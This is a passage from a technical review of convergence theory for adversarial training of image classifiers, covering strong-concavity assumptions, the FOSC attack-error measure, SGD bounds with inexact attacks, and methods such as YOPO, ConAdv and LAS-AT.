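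Sinha and colleagues checked the condition on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. They set γ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image (9.21). Their experiments use the full squared distance as the cost, so the penalty adds a downward curvature of 2γ. At the trained weights, the penalized attack problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. With half that γ, strong concavity failed for over 10% of the data, and they say that their method is then a heuristic like the others.

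The check is encouraging for small perturbations, but it covers only the weights at the end of training, and the lemma requires the condition at all the weights that training visits. The suggested way to verify the condition is also approximate, because it uses the second derivatives at each data point, which do not limit the curvature at nearby inputs. The other 2% of images matter too, because a kink in the worst-case loss of one image puts a kink in the average, although a small one when there are 60,000 images.

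The method also excludes ReLU and the maximum norm, both standard in adversarial training. The function max(0, u) − (γ/2)u² has an upward kink at zero, so it is not concave for any γ. Sinha and colleagues therefore used ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Subtracting a penalty on ‖x' − x‖∞² does not add downward curvature in every direction, since changing a pixel other than the most perturbed one can leave the norm unchanged. For this norm they offer an algorithm without the convergence guarantee.

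### Convex where the lemma needs concave

Without a penalty, the standard losses curve the wrong way. Consider logistic regression, a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and loss f(θ, x') = log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x'⟩)). Let s be the probability it assigns to the wrong class. The second derivative of the loss along a direction v in input space is

s(1 − s)⟨θ, v⟩²

which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in the input, and it is flat along every direction perpendicular to θ. Strong concavity requires a second derivative of −μ or less in every direction, so it fails for every μ > 0 and every radius.

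Liu and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of the resulting kink. The loss is log(1 + exp(θx')), where x' is the perturbed version of the clean input x = 1. The worst x' is 1 + ε for positive θ and 1 − ε for negative θ. At θ = 0 the slope with respect to θ is x'/2, so it jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 as θ crosses zero from below. For ε = 0.6 the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so training can still lower the loss by decreasing θ. For ε = 1.2 they are −0.1 and 1.1, so the minimum is at the kink, and the best classifier has θ = 0 and ignores its input.

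Neural networks with ReLU activations inherit the convexity piece by piece. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each one its outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant. The outputs before conversion to probabilities are called logits. If p is the vector of class probabilities, the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ. For any vector v,

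vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σ pᵢvᵢ)²

The right-hand side is the variance of a random variable that equals vᵢ with probability pᵢ, so it cannot be negative. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) proves the same fact using the matrix's eigenvalues. Within a region the logits are linear in the input, so the second derivatives with respect to the input are W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ, where W holds the slopes of the logits. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives this formula and shows that the resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

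Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, add that the rank of this matrix is at most about the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 3,072 colour values per image, so the loss has no curvature in more than 3,000 independent directions.

The loss of a ReLU network can bend downward where two regions meet, so it need not be convex overall. But strong concavity must hold for every pair of allowed inputs, including pairs in the same region. Any ball of positive radius contains an open subset of at least one region. Within that subset the loss lies on or above its tangent planes, while strong concavity would put it strictly below them. So for ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, the assumption in the theorem of Wang and colleagues is false for every radius and every choice of weights. Max-pooling, which their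 networks use, is also piecewise linear, so the same argument applies.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, also reject the assumption, partly on empirical grounds. If the attack problem were strongly concave, Φ would be smooth, and standard theory would bound the gap between training and test loss by a quantity inversely proportional to the number of training examples. They think this fits poorly with the large gaps seen in practice. That evidence is weaker than the convexity argument, because the bound requires a step size below the inverse of the smoothness constant, and a tiny μ would make that constant enormous and the permitted step size tiny.

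### Does the penalty justify assuming concavity on the ball?

Wang and colleagues defend their assumption in one sentence, saying that it can be verified through the relation between robust optimization and its distributional version, and citing Sinha and colleagues and related work by Lee and Raginsky. But the penalty method makes f − γc strongly concave, which implies only that any upward curvature of f is below γ, so f could still be convex. Sinha and colleagues themselves describe the attack problem on the ball as "generally non-concave".

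Nor does the duality theorem carry smoothness over to a fixed budget. Take the linear loss θx' with one data point at 0 and let ρ = ε²/2, the cost of moving that point a distance ε. For fixed γ, the penalized loss is θ²/(2γ), which is smooth. The right-hand side of the duality formula is the minimum over γ of

γε²/2 + θ²/(2γ)

For θ ≠ 0 the minimum is at γ = |θ|/ε, and its value is ε|θ|, the kinked function from before. The penalty coefficient γ that corresponds to a fixed radius depends on the weights and goes to zero as θ does, so no single γ gives strong concavity for all weights. The theorem of Wang and colleagues still holds when its condition is met, and replacing their loss with a penalized one can satisfy that condition. But this changes the objective, and the penalty then determines how robust the trained network is.

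### What the replies establish

To support the smoothness assumptions on f, both Wang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues cite results that very wide ReLU networks are semi-smooth, meaning that a weakened form of the smoothness inequality holds. These results do not support strong concavity, because they describe how the loss changes with the weights, and a wide ReLU network still has linear regions in its input space.

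A small radius ε does not guarantee strong concavity either. Wang and colleagues remark that the attack problem "becomes more concave and easier to solve" as ε shrinks. It does become easier, because a smooth loss is almost linear on a small enough ball, and one gradient step then nearly solves the problem. But a linear function has μ = 0, and if a loss with continuous second derivatives curves upward in some direction at the clean input, it does so on every ball around that input.

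The gradient can jump by at most 2εL_θx, so reducing the radius ε from 8/255 to 2/255 cuts this bound to a quarter. Xiao and colleagues call a loss with this property approximately smooth and derive a descent inequality with an extra term, the jump bound times the step length. The inequality guarantees descent only while the gradient is longer than 2εL_θx. They note that the property does not improve on the convergence rate for general nonsmooth losses. Proofs for losses with kinks use a different measure of progress.

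Liu and colleagues note that sigmoid, tanh and ELU satisfy the smoothness conditions on f, while ReLU does not. Smooth activations make L_xx finite, as the penalty method requires, and allow the loss to curve downward around a maximum. They don't guarantee this downward curvature. The logistic regression loss, for example, is smooth but convex.

Smoothness also doesn't require strong concavity on the whole ball. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) observe that the last step of the lemma uses only the speed of the worst perturbation. If x*(θ) moves at most C times as fast as the weights, for whatever reason, then Φ is smooth with constant L_θθ + C·L_θx. For logistic regression with perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε, the worst input is x − εyθ/‖θ‖. This input moves around a sphere as θ turns, and C = ε/m as long as ‖θ‖ stays above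 some m > 0. So Φ is smooth away from θ = 0 even though the loss is convex in the input. Under the maximum norm, no such C holds when a weight changes sign, because the worst input is a corner of the box and one of its coordinates jumps by 2ε.

Kanai and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear models. Suppose the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the ball and the loss curves downward there at a rate of at least c in every direction. Then, for nearby weights, the worst perturbation moves at most L_θx/c times as fast as the weights, which gives a local version of the lemma. They prove a similar result for worst perturbations on the boundary of a Euclidean ball, but their proof does not work for the maximum norm, which is not twice differentiable.

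These results follow one local maximum as the weights change. Another local maximum can become higher, and the worst perturbation then jumps to it, however sharply the loss curves around each. Some defences also flatten the loss around each input so that perturbations do less damage, but this tends to reduce c, which increases the bound on how fast the gradient of Φ can change.

As a remedy, Kanai and colleagues smooth the robust loss directly with EntropySGD. Chaudhari and colleagues introduced this method for standard training, and it replaces the loss at θ with a kind of average over nearby weights. Kanai and colleagues prove that this average is smooth on bounded sets even if Φ has kinks. On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2% for one network and from 51.9% to 53.3% for a larger one. Training accuracy fell while test accuracy rose, so at least part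 of the gain probably came from less overfitting.

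## The convergence theorem for SGD with approximate attacks

If the attack problem is strongly concave, the robust loss Φ is smooth, and the benchmark analysis of SGD applies to it provided that every attack finds the exact worst perturbation. Practical attacks only approximate this perturbation. Sinha et al. and Wang et al. proved that SGD with an inner attack still approaches a stationary point, to within a margin that depends on the attack error.

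### A measure of attack error

The natural measure is the loss gap, the largest loss in the allowed region minus the loss at the perturbed input x̂ that the attack found. Computing it requires knowing the maximum. Wang and colleagues instead use a quantity that needs only the input gradient at x̂, which they call the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC):

c(x̂) = max { ⟨x' − x̂, ∇ₓ f(θ, x̂)⟩ : ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

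This is the largest increase in loss that the tangent plane at x̂ predicts for any move within the allowed region. The idea comes from a 1956 algorithm by Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe. Under the maximum norm, each coordinate of x' can vary separately, and the best choice is always the edge of the box towards which the loss slopes upward. This gives the closed form

c(x̂) = ε ‖∇ₓ f(θ, x̂)‖₁ − ⟨x̂ − x, ∇ₓ f(θ, x̂)⟩

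where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Suppose that ε = 0.03 and that an image has two pixels, with slopes 2 and −1, which the attack has raised by 0.03 and 0.01. The pixel with slope 2 is already at the correct edge and contributes 0.06 − 0.06 = 0. The other pixel should have gone down, and it contributes 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. So FOSC is 0.04.

FOSC is zero when every pixel either has zero slope or is at the edge of its allowed range in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss is concave in the input, it never rises above its tangent planes, so the loss gap is at most FOSC. Without concavity, FOSC can be zero at a point that does not maximize the loss. For the earlier loss θu² with θ positive, FOSC is zero at the clean input u = 0, where the loss is lowest.

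### The two theorems

Wang and colleagues assume the conditions of the smoothness lemma. They also assume that the minibatch gradient at the exact worst inputs has variance at most σ², and that every attack reaches a FOSC of δ or less. Let Δ be the initial value of Φ minus its minimum, and let L = L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/μ, the lemma's constant. With the constant step size η = √(Δ/(LTσ²)) and T ≥ LΔ/σ²,

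average of E‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_θx²δ/μ

The noise term, 4σ√(LΔ/T), shrinks as the number of steps grows. The floor, 2L_θx²δ/μ, stays the same however long training runs.

The theorem of Sinha and colleagues concerns the penalized problem, so Φ becomes the average of φ_γ and μ becomes γ − L_xx. Their δ bounds the loss gap of the penalized attack problem. With step size √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), they state

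average of E‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² ≤ σ√(8LΔ/T) + 2L_θx²δ/μ

The factor √8 ≈ 2.8 is the same as in the leading term of the benchmark for ordinary SGD. Because the bound depends on the square root of T, replacing 4 with √8 halves the number of steps the bound requires. However, the last inequality in the paper's proof gives √18 ≈ 4.2 with the stated step size. A tighter argument gives √8 if the step size is at most 1/L and the variance bound also covers the gradients at the inputs the attack finds.

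### The proof

Write g for the minibatch gradient at the exact worst inputs and ĝ for the one at the attacked inputs, which the training loop uses. By Danskin's theorem, the expected value of g is ∇Φ. The total error therefore splits into sampling noise and attack error:

ĝ − ∇Φ = (g − ∇Φ) + (ĝ − g)

The proof by Wang and colleagues, with a slightly shorter first step, goes as follows:

1. Let d be the distance from x̂ to the worst input x*. Strong concavity with the tangent plane at x̂ gives f(θ, x*) ≤ f(θ, x̂) + δ − (μ/2)d², because FOSC is at most δ. With the tangent plane at x*, it gives f(θ, x̂) ≤ f(θ, x*) − (μ/2)d², because the loss cannot rise to first order from its maximum. Adding the two gives d ≤ √(δ/μ).
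2. The weight gradient changes at most L_θx times as fast as the input. So ‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ L_θx √(δ/μ).
3. Since Φ is smooth, the step θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηĝ satisfies Φ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ Φ(θₜ) − η⟨∇Φ(θₜ), ĝ⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖ĝ‖².
4. Substitute the split for ĝ and take the expectation. The product of ∇Φ and the sampling noise averages to zero. The product of ∇Φ and the attack error may not, but it is at most half the sum of their squared lengths. For η ≤ 1/L, this leaves E[Φ(θₜ₊₁)] ≤ Φ(θₜ) − (η/2)‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² + ηL_θx²δ/μ + Lη²σ².
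5. Add these inequalities over all T steps. The intermediate values of Φ cancel, which is why this is called a telescoping sum, and the total decrease in Φ is at most Δ. Dividing by ηT/2 bounds the average squared gradient norm by 2Δ/(ηT) + 2Lησ² + 2L_θx²δ/μ.
6. A longer step reduces 2Δ/(ηT) but increases 2Lησ². Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(Δ/(LTσ²)), where each is 2σ√(LΔ/T). The condition T ≥ LΔ/σ² keeps η at or below 1/L.

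The same argument proves the benchmark for ordinary SGD. Without attack error, ‖ĝ‖² has expected value at most ‖∇Φ‖² + σ², and step 5 gives the bound 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ². Taking η as the smaller of 1/L and √(2Δ/(LTσ²)) then gives 2LΔ/T + 2σ√(2LΔ/T), the bound of Ghadimi and Lan.

Sinha and colleagues use the same outline. A loss gap of δ allows a distance of up to √(2δ/μ), compared with √(δ/μ) for a FOSC of δ, so their floor has a factor of 2. Wang and colleagues get the same factor by rounding 1 + Lη up to 2. The two floors therefore look identical, although δ is a loss gap in the first and a FOSC in the second.

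### Why the floor remains

In step 4, the sampling noise term has a factor of η², while the attack error and progress terms each have a factor of η. Halving the step size therefore halves the sampling noise relative to the progress, but does not change the ratio of attack error to progress.

The earlier linear loss θx' gives an example where training stops exactly at the floor of Sinha and colleagues. With the clean input at 0 and the penalty (γ/2)x'², the robust loss is θ²/(2γ), which is also the loss gap at the clean input. If the attack starts at the clean input and stops once the loss gap is at most δ, it returns that input unchanged whenever |θ| ≤ √(2δγ). The weight gradient at the clean input is 0, so training stops. At θ = √(2δγ), the squared gradient of the robust loss is 2δ/γ, which equals the floor because L_θx = 1 and μ = γ. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.005, training can stop at θ = 0.1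 instead of 0.

The theorem uses a single δ for the whole run, but the proof adds the errors step by step. If the attacks at step t have error δₜ, a constant step size gives a floor of

(2L_θx²/μ) × (1/T) Σ δₜ

So the floor depends on the average attack error, not the largest. If δ is 0.01 for the first fifth of the run and 0.0001 afterwards, the average is about 0.0021. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) has a similar result for a different minimax method. There, an approximate maximizer adds its average error to the bound, so an average error of order K^(−1/2) over K steps preserves the rate. For SGD with an inner attack, an average δ of order 1/√T would likewise make the floor shrink as fast as the noise term.

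This matters for the training method that Wang and colleagues propose, which stops attacking an image once its FOSC falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls linearly from 0.5 to 0 over the first 100 of 120 epochs (passes through the training data), and averages about 0.21 over the run. But they divide the step size by ten at epochs 60 and 100, and when step sizes vary, the proof weights each squared gradient and each δₜ by the step size. This gives the first 60 epochs 93% of the total weight and raises the average threshold to 0.34, so the bound mostly describes the model parameters from the first half of training, when the attacks are weakest.

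One can avoid this by applying the theorem starting from a later step. Early attack errors then affect the guarantee only through the value of Φ at that step. So weak attacks early in training need not spoil the guarantee for later weights, but the theorem does not explain Wang and colleagues' finding that such attacks improve robustness.

The thresholds also do not guarantee a given δ, because the attack stops after a fixed maximum number of steps even if FOSC is still above the threshold. To apply the theorem, one has to measure the FOSC of the inputs used in training.

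### A numerical example

Let L_θθ = 10, L_θx = L_xθ = 5, Δ = 2.3 and σ = 1. The table shows the number of steps that reduces the noise term to 0.01 and the attack error that gives a floor of 0.01, both calculated from the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

| μ | L | Steps for a noise term of 0.01 | Floor | δ for a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 12.9 million | 50δ | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 260 | 95.7 million | 500δ | 0.00002 |

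For μ = 1, the number of steps is 16 × 35 × 2.3/0.01² = 12.88 million. Dividing μ by ten requires attacks that are ten times as accurate and 7.4 times as many steps. Even then, the two terms add up to 0.02, which corresponds to a typical gradient norm of about 0.14.

These constants are only illustrative, since nobody knows them for a real network. In practice, 120 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with minibatches of 128 take about 47,000 steps, and the noise term for μ = 1 would then be 0.17. The theorem prescribes a step size of about 0.00007 for the 12.9 million steps, whereas Wang and colleagues started their training at 0.01.

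Larger minibatches reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples. Averaging gradients over 100 independent examples divides σ² by 100, so 129,000 steps are enough for μ = 1, but each step requires 100 times as many gradients. The larger minibatch does not change the floor of 50δ.

### How many attack steps a given error needs

The theorem of Wang and colleagues takes δ as given. To find the number of attack steps, one also needs the constant L_xx, which limits how fast the input gradient changes with the input. For projected gradient ascent with step size 1/L_xx on a μ-strongly concave loss, a standard result is that each step multiplies the squared distance to the worst input by at most 1 − μ/L_xx. The proof needs a squared distance of at most δ/μ, so if the attack starts at distance D from the worst input, it is enough to take

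K ≥ (L_xx/μ) ln(μD²/δ)

steps. Accuracy is therefore cheap, since dividing δ by ten adds only 2.3 L_xx/μ steps. A flat attack problem is more expensive. In a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values and ε = 8/255, no allowed input is farther than about 1.74 from the clean one. If L_xx = 10, the attack error in the table takes about 96 steps for μ = 1 and about 960 for μ = 0.1. Combined with the larger number of weight updates, this makes the total number of attack steps about 74 times as large. Bringing FOSC itself below a small δ can take about twice as many steps, because FOSC may shrink only in proportion to the distance, not its square.

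Sinha and colleagues assume a finite L_xx, so the count applies directly to their method. The input gradient of the penalized loss changes at a rate of at most γ + L_xx, and the loss has a strong concavity constant of γ − L_xx. If L_xx = 100, the ratio of these constants is 3 for γ = 200, 21 for γ = 110 and 201 for γ = 101. Reducing the squared distance by a factor of 1,000 then takes about 21, 145 and 1,390 steps respectively. The extra robustness from a smaller penalty therefore requires longer attacks. In Sinha and colleagues' implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary SGD.

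The standard PGD attack does not follow this count because it uses only the signs of the gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the sign step by replacing the loss with a linear approximation, whose maximum over the box is at a corner. Near a maximum inside the box, an ordinary gradient step gets shorter as the slope decreases, but a sign step keeps its full length. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the loss peaks at 105. Steps of 2 take it to 102, 104 and 106, and it then alternates between 104 and 106. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image ended up 1 away from its peak, the squared distance would be 0.047 and the floor in the numerical example would rise from 0.01 to 2.4.

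However, if the loss is nearly linear and the worst input is a corner, four sign steps of size 2/255 reach it exactly from a clean image with ε = 8/255. Sign steps therefore work well on a kind of loss that is not strongly concave. The theorem also covers a sign-based attack if its FOSC is at most δ, but strong concavity alone does not bound the number of sign steps needed to reach δ.

### Frozen gradients

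Later theorems keep the proof's outline but substitute a different source of attack error. In *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) analyzed YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), a method that reduces the computation needed for attacks. Because a perturbation enters a network only through its first layer, YOPO computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, holds it fixed, and updates the perturbation n times, differentiating only the first layer each time. Repeating this m times gives mn attack steps with m backward passes through the whole network.

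For N weight updates, Seidman and colleagues state the same noise term, 4σ√(LΔ/N), and a floor of (5L_θx²/μ) R(m, n), where

R(m, n) = D L_xx² (1 − μ/L_xx)^(mn+1) + (2C²/L_xx)(2/μ + 1/(2L_xx))(n − 1)²

Here D is the size of the allowed region and C depends on the network. The term with the power mn + 1 is the error from stopping after finitely many steps. The term with (n − 1)² comes from frozen gradients and vanishes when n = 1, because every step uses a fresh gradient. Increasing m always lowers the bound, but increasing n eventually raises it. In the MNIST experiments with m = 5 and m = 10, robust accuracy after ten epochs also dropped quickly once n passed a certain point.

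The match is only qualitative, because C can be very large. If every layer and its derivative change at most twice as fast as their inputs, the paper's formula gives C ≈ 1.5 billion for an eight-layer network, which makes the bound useless for any n above 1.

The assumptions, smooth gradients and strong concavity, are compatible with each other, and Seidman and colleagues note that they exclude ReLU. But the argument has three gaps:

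- R(m, n) bounds the squared length of the input gradient, and strong concavity turns a gradient of length r into a distance of at most r/μ. So the squared distance is at most R/μ², and the floor should scale with 1/μ², not 1/μ. At μ = 0.1 this makes it ten times as large.
- The input gradient approaches zero only if the worst input lies inside the allowed region. At a maximum on the edge, where attacks with the maximum norm often end, the gradient need not be zero.
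- The theorem trains on the perturbation with the smallest input gradient among all mn steps, but the algorithm uses the last one. Finding the smallest would require a full gradient at every step, which is the cost YOPO is meant to avoid.

FOSC would fix the problem at the edge, because it can be zero there.

### Stale attacks

Adversarial training is slow to run on many processors because the attack on a minibatch must finish before the weight update can begin. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training*, remove this delay with ConAdv, which attacks each minibatch using the weights from τ steps earlier (τ = 1 in practice), so the next attack can run during the current update. The method aims for accuracy on clean images and minimizes the average of the clean and robust losses.

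The smoothness lemma gives the extra error. If no update gradient is longer than M, the weights move at most ητM in τ steps, so the worst input moves at most (L_xθ/μ)ητM. Adding the error of the attack itself, λ by a criterion similar to FOSC, puts the perturbed input within

(L_xθ/μ)ητM + √(λ/μ)

of the current worst input. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

As printed, the strong concavity assumption contradicts the smoothness assumption, because it subtracts (μ/2)‖x₁ − x₂‖ without squaring the norm. Adding the inequality to its copy with x₁ and x₂ swapped shows that the input gradients at any two different inputs differ by at least μ, however close the inputs are, which is impossible for a smooth loss. The proof uses the squared norm, so the missing square is probably a misprint. The stated noise term, 2σ√(LΔ/T), is half of what the proof gives, so the true guarantee requires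 four times as many steps to make the noise term equally small.

Another slip makes the result look worse than it is. The final bound replaces the step size η in the stale error with 1/L, which turns this error into a permanent floor. But η shrinks like 1/√T, and so does the distance due to staleness. In the numerical example with μ = 1, η is 400 times smaller than 1/L. The experiments also suggest that a delay of one step does not reduce accuracy on clean images. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs, Liu and colleagues report the same clean accuracy with stale and current attacks at every minibatch size from about 1,000 to 96,000. With 32,000 images per minibatch, stale attacks cut the training time from 1,191 seconds to 677. The effect of staleness on robustness remains open.

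### Learned attacks

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network, the strategy network, to choose the perturbation radius, step size and number of PGD steps for each image. Training rewards this network for raising the classifier's loss and for meeting two other goals. The paper's theorem has the usual noise term, 4σ√(LΔ/T), and a floor of 5L_wθ²δ/μ. Here w is the classifier's weights, θ is the strategy network's weights, and L_wθ limits how much the classifier's gradient changes with θ.

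The theorem's assumptions concern different variables. Strong concavity applies to the strategy network's weights, but δ measures how well the attack solves the problem in the perturbed input. Wang and colleagues' proof uses strong concavity to turn δ into a distance, which works only because both concern the same variable. Here, a near-optimal perturbed image does not establish how close the strategy network is to its best weights. The statement also uses σ for both the attack error and the noise. One could repair the theorem by letting δ measure how far the strategy network is from its optimum.

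Even so, strong concavity would be hard to satisfy because it allows only one maximizer. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. So if the best strategy network has two hidden units with different weights, and the feasible set includes the swapped version, there are at least two maximizers. Jia and colleagues report gains in robust accuracy, but the theorem does not explain them.

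Changing the objective can remove the attack error. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) analyzes training that chooses one of K attacks at random at each step. It treats the loss under each attack as a given function of the weights and minimizes a weighted average of these functions. This leaves no inner maximum to approximate and no δ, but the result does not cover perturbations that all K attacks miss.

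### What the theorem leaves out

Some features of real training fit into the proof with small changes. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, amounts to adding a small quadratic term to Φ. Reducing the step size during training, as Wang and colleagues do, changes the plain average into a weighted one.

Momentum is harder to include. Their experiments used momentum of 0.9, which makes each update a mixture of gradients from many earlier steps. Those gradients were computed at different weights, so the inequality in step 3 no longer describes the update, and a proof would have to bound how far the weights have moved since. Training also usually goes through the whole dataset in a random order before repeating any example. Within an epoch, the next minibatch therefore depends on which images have already been used, and its expected gradient need not be ∇Φ.

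Their networks also use batch normalization, which makes the loss on each image depend on the other images in its minibatch. The average gradient over minibatches is therefore the gradient of a different objective, one that changes with the minibatch size.

The convergence proof does not cover networks with ReLU or max-pooling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these operations violate the conditions of Danskin's theorem, but say that FOSC still allows a guarantee because it ensures an approximate maximizer. However, the proof compares ĝ with the gradient at the exact maximizer and relies on Danskin's theorem to equate that gradient with ∇Φ. It also relies on strong concavity, which ReLU networks lack, to show that a small FOSC implies a small distance to the exact maximizer.

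## What bounded gradient variance assumes

The convergence theorem for SGD with an inner attack assumes that a single constant, σ², bounds the gradient variance at all values of the weights. Whether such a constant exists depends on the source of the randomness and how far the weights can move.

### Sources of noise

Robust training picks each minibatch at random, alters each image at random (data augmentation), and starts each PGD attack from a random point. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard augmentation on CIFAR-10, which pads each side of the image by four pixels, crops it back to its original size at a random position, and flips it left to right at random.

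The 81 crop positions and the flip give 162 versions of each image. With augmentation, Φ becomes an average over about 8.1 million altered images instead of 50,000 originals. Augmentation adds variance, but the gradient of the worst-case loss at a randomly altered image is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of this new average.

An attack's random starting point can affect the weight gradient, because two attacks on the same image can end at different perturbations. It has no effect if the attack problem has one solution and every attack reaches it. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, σ² bounds the variance only of gradients at the exact worst-case inputs, so any effect of the starting point counts as attack error.

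Suppose that the weight gradient is 1 at an image's worst perturbation and −1 at another local maximum, and that the attack finds the worst one in 80% of runs. The computed gradient then averages 0.6 and has variance 0.64. The true gradient is 1, so the bias is −0.4. In general, if ĝ averages B independent draws, each with variance V and the same expected value, then

E‖ĝ − ∇Φ‖² = V/B + ‖b‖², where b = E[ĝ] − ∇Φ

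The cross term vanishes because ĝ − E[ĝ] averages to zero. If every image is like this one, the expected squared error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 for one image and 0.005 + 0.16 = 0.165 for 128. A larger minibatch reduces only the first term, so the expected squared error cannot fall below 0.16.

The bias stays fixed only if the attack on each image is independent of the minibatch size B. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) traces weaker attacks to the common practice of averaging the loss over the minibatch during the attack, which divides every input gradient by B. This scaling does not affect a sign step unless it rounds a pixel's gradient to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, a gradient of 10⁻⁶ divided by 128 rounds to zero, and the attack stops changing that pixel. Summing the losses avoids the division without extra computation.

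### When the bound holds and when it fails

Sinha and colleagues note that bounded variance holds whenever every example's weight gradient has length at most σ for all weights and inputs. This follows because the variance never exceeds the average squared length of the gradient. Logistic regression meets this condition because its weight gradient is the input multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, the gradient's squared length is at most 3,072, whatever the weights.

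Least squares does not satisfy the bounded variance assumption. For the loss (θz)²/2 with a random input z, the gradient is θz², so its variance is θ² Var(z²), which grows without limit as θ does. If z is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the variance is 2.25θ², or 22,500 at θ = 100. A worst-case attack of radius 0.5 changes these inputs to 1.5 and 2.5, which raises the variance to 4θ². Restricting the weights to |θ| ≤ R gives the bound σ² = 4R², but the theorem of Sinha and colleagues allows any weights.

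Neural networks can also violate the bounded-variance assumption, even with cross-entropy loss. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab, and give it two training examples with the same input 1 and opposite labels. The losses are log(1 + exp(−ab)) and log(1 + exp(ab)). Their gradients differ by (b, a), so the gradient variance is (a² + b²)/4. At a = 0 the average loss is at its minimum, ln 2, and the average gradient is zero, but the variance is b²/4 and b can be arbitrarily large.

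### The lower bound and smoother samples

Under bounded variance alone, the τ⁻⁴ lower bound of Arjevani and colleagues is the product of LΔ/τ², the number of steps needed without noise, and σ²/τ², the number of samples needed to estimate one gradient to within τ. With L = 10, Δ = 2.3, σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 2,300 × 100 = 230,000, ignoring constants. For convex losses, the number of samples needed for estimation is added to the number of noise-free steps instead of multiplying it.

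For a fixed training set of n examples, a full gradient requires n per-example gradients, so it takes less computation than sampling once σ²/τ² exceeds n. With 50,000 images and σ = 1, this happens when τ is below about 0.0045.

The methods that reach order τ⁻³ rely on mean-squared smoothness, which requires that, for the same random draw z,

E‖g(θ, z) − g(θ', z)‖² ≤ L̄² ‖θ − θ'‖²

Methods such as SPIDER exploit this by keeping a running gradient estimate v. At each step they compute the gradient on the same minibatch at the old and new weights and add the difference to v. The weights have barely moved, so the difference contains little noise. These methods need on the order of L̄Δσ/τ³ gradient evaluations, or 23,000 in the example with L̄ = 10. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) lists the same contrast between τ⁻⁴ and τ⁻³ for methods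 that update both variables together.

In adversarial training, this condition follows from the smoothness lemma if the attack problem is strongly concave and every attack is exact. Each step then requires attacking the same minibatch at two sets of weights. If the attacks are inexact, their errors may not cancel, however close the two sets of weights are. At a kink, the gradient itself can jump by up to 2εL_θx, and the method loses its advantage.

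### Variance that grows with the loss

Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, replace bounded variance with expected smoothness,

E‖g(θ)‖² ≤ 2A(F(θ) − inf F) + B₁‖∇F(θ)‖² + C

for some constants A, B₁ and C. Bounded variance is the special case A = 0, B₁ = 1 and C = σ². An older relaxation, relaxed growth, omits the loss gap, and Khaled and Richtárik built a problem with only two functions that violates it. They also proved that expected smoothness holds automatically when training samples from finitely many smooth losses that are bounded below. SGD keeps its τ⁻⁴ rate.

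The result fits adversarial training well because, under the smoothness lemma, each example's worst-case loss φᵢ is smooth with constant L, and cross-entropy is never negative. A gradient step of size 1/L lowers φᵢ by at least ‖∇φᵢ‖²/(2L), and φᵢ cannot fall below zero, so ‖∇φᵢ‖² ≤ 2Lφᵢ. Averaging over the examples gives E‖g‖² ≤ 2LΦ(θ). When attacks are exact, the other conditions of Wang and colleagues' theorem therefore make its separate variance assumption unnecessary.

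The proof changes only slightly. Let hₜ be Φ(θₜ) minus the minimum Φ*. The descent inequality becomes

E[hₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 + L²η²)hₜ − η‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² + L²η²Φ*

The factor 1 + L²η² lets errors accumulate, but with η = 1/(L√T) its product over T steps is less than e ≈ 2.72. A weighted average of the expected squared gradient norms is then at most L(eΔ + Φ*)/√T.

The new bound has a larger constant. In the earlier numerical example with μ = 1 (L = 35, Δ = 2.3), and with Φ* = 0, reaching 0.01 takes about 479 million steps, compared with 12.9 million for σ = 1. The new bound allows a variance of up to 2 × 35 × 2.3 = 161 at the start.

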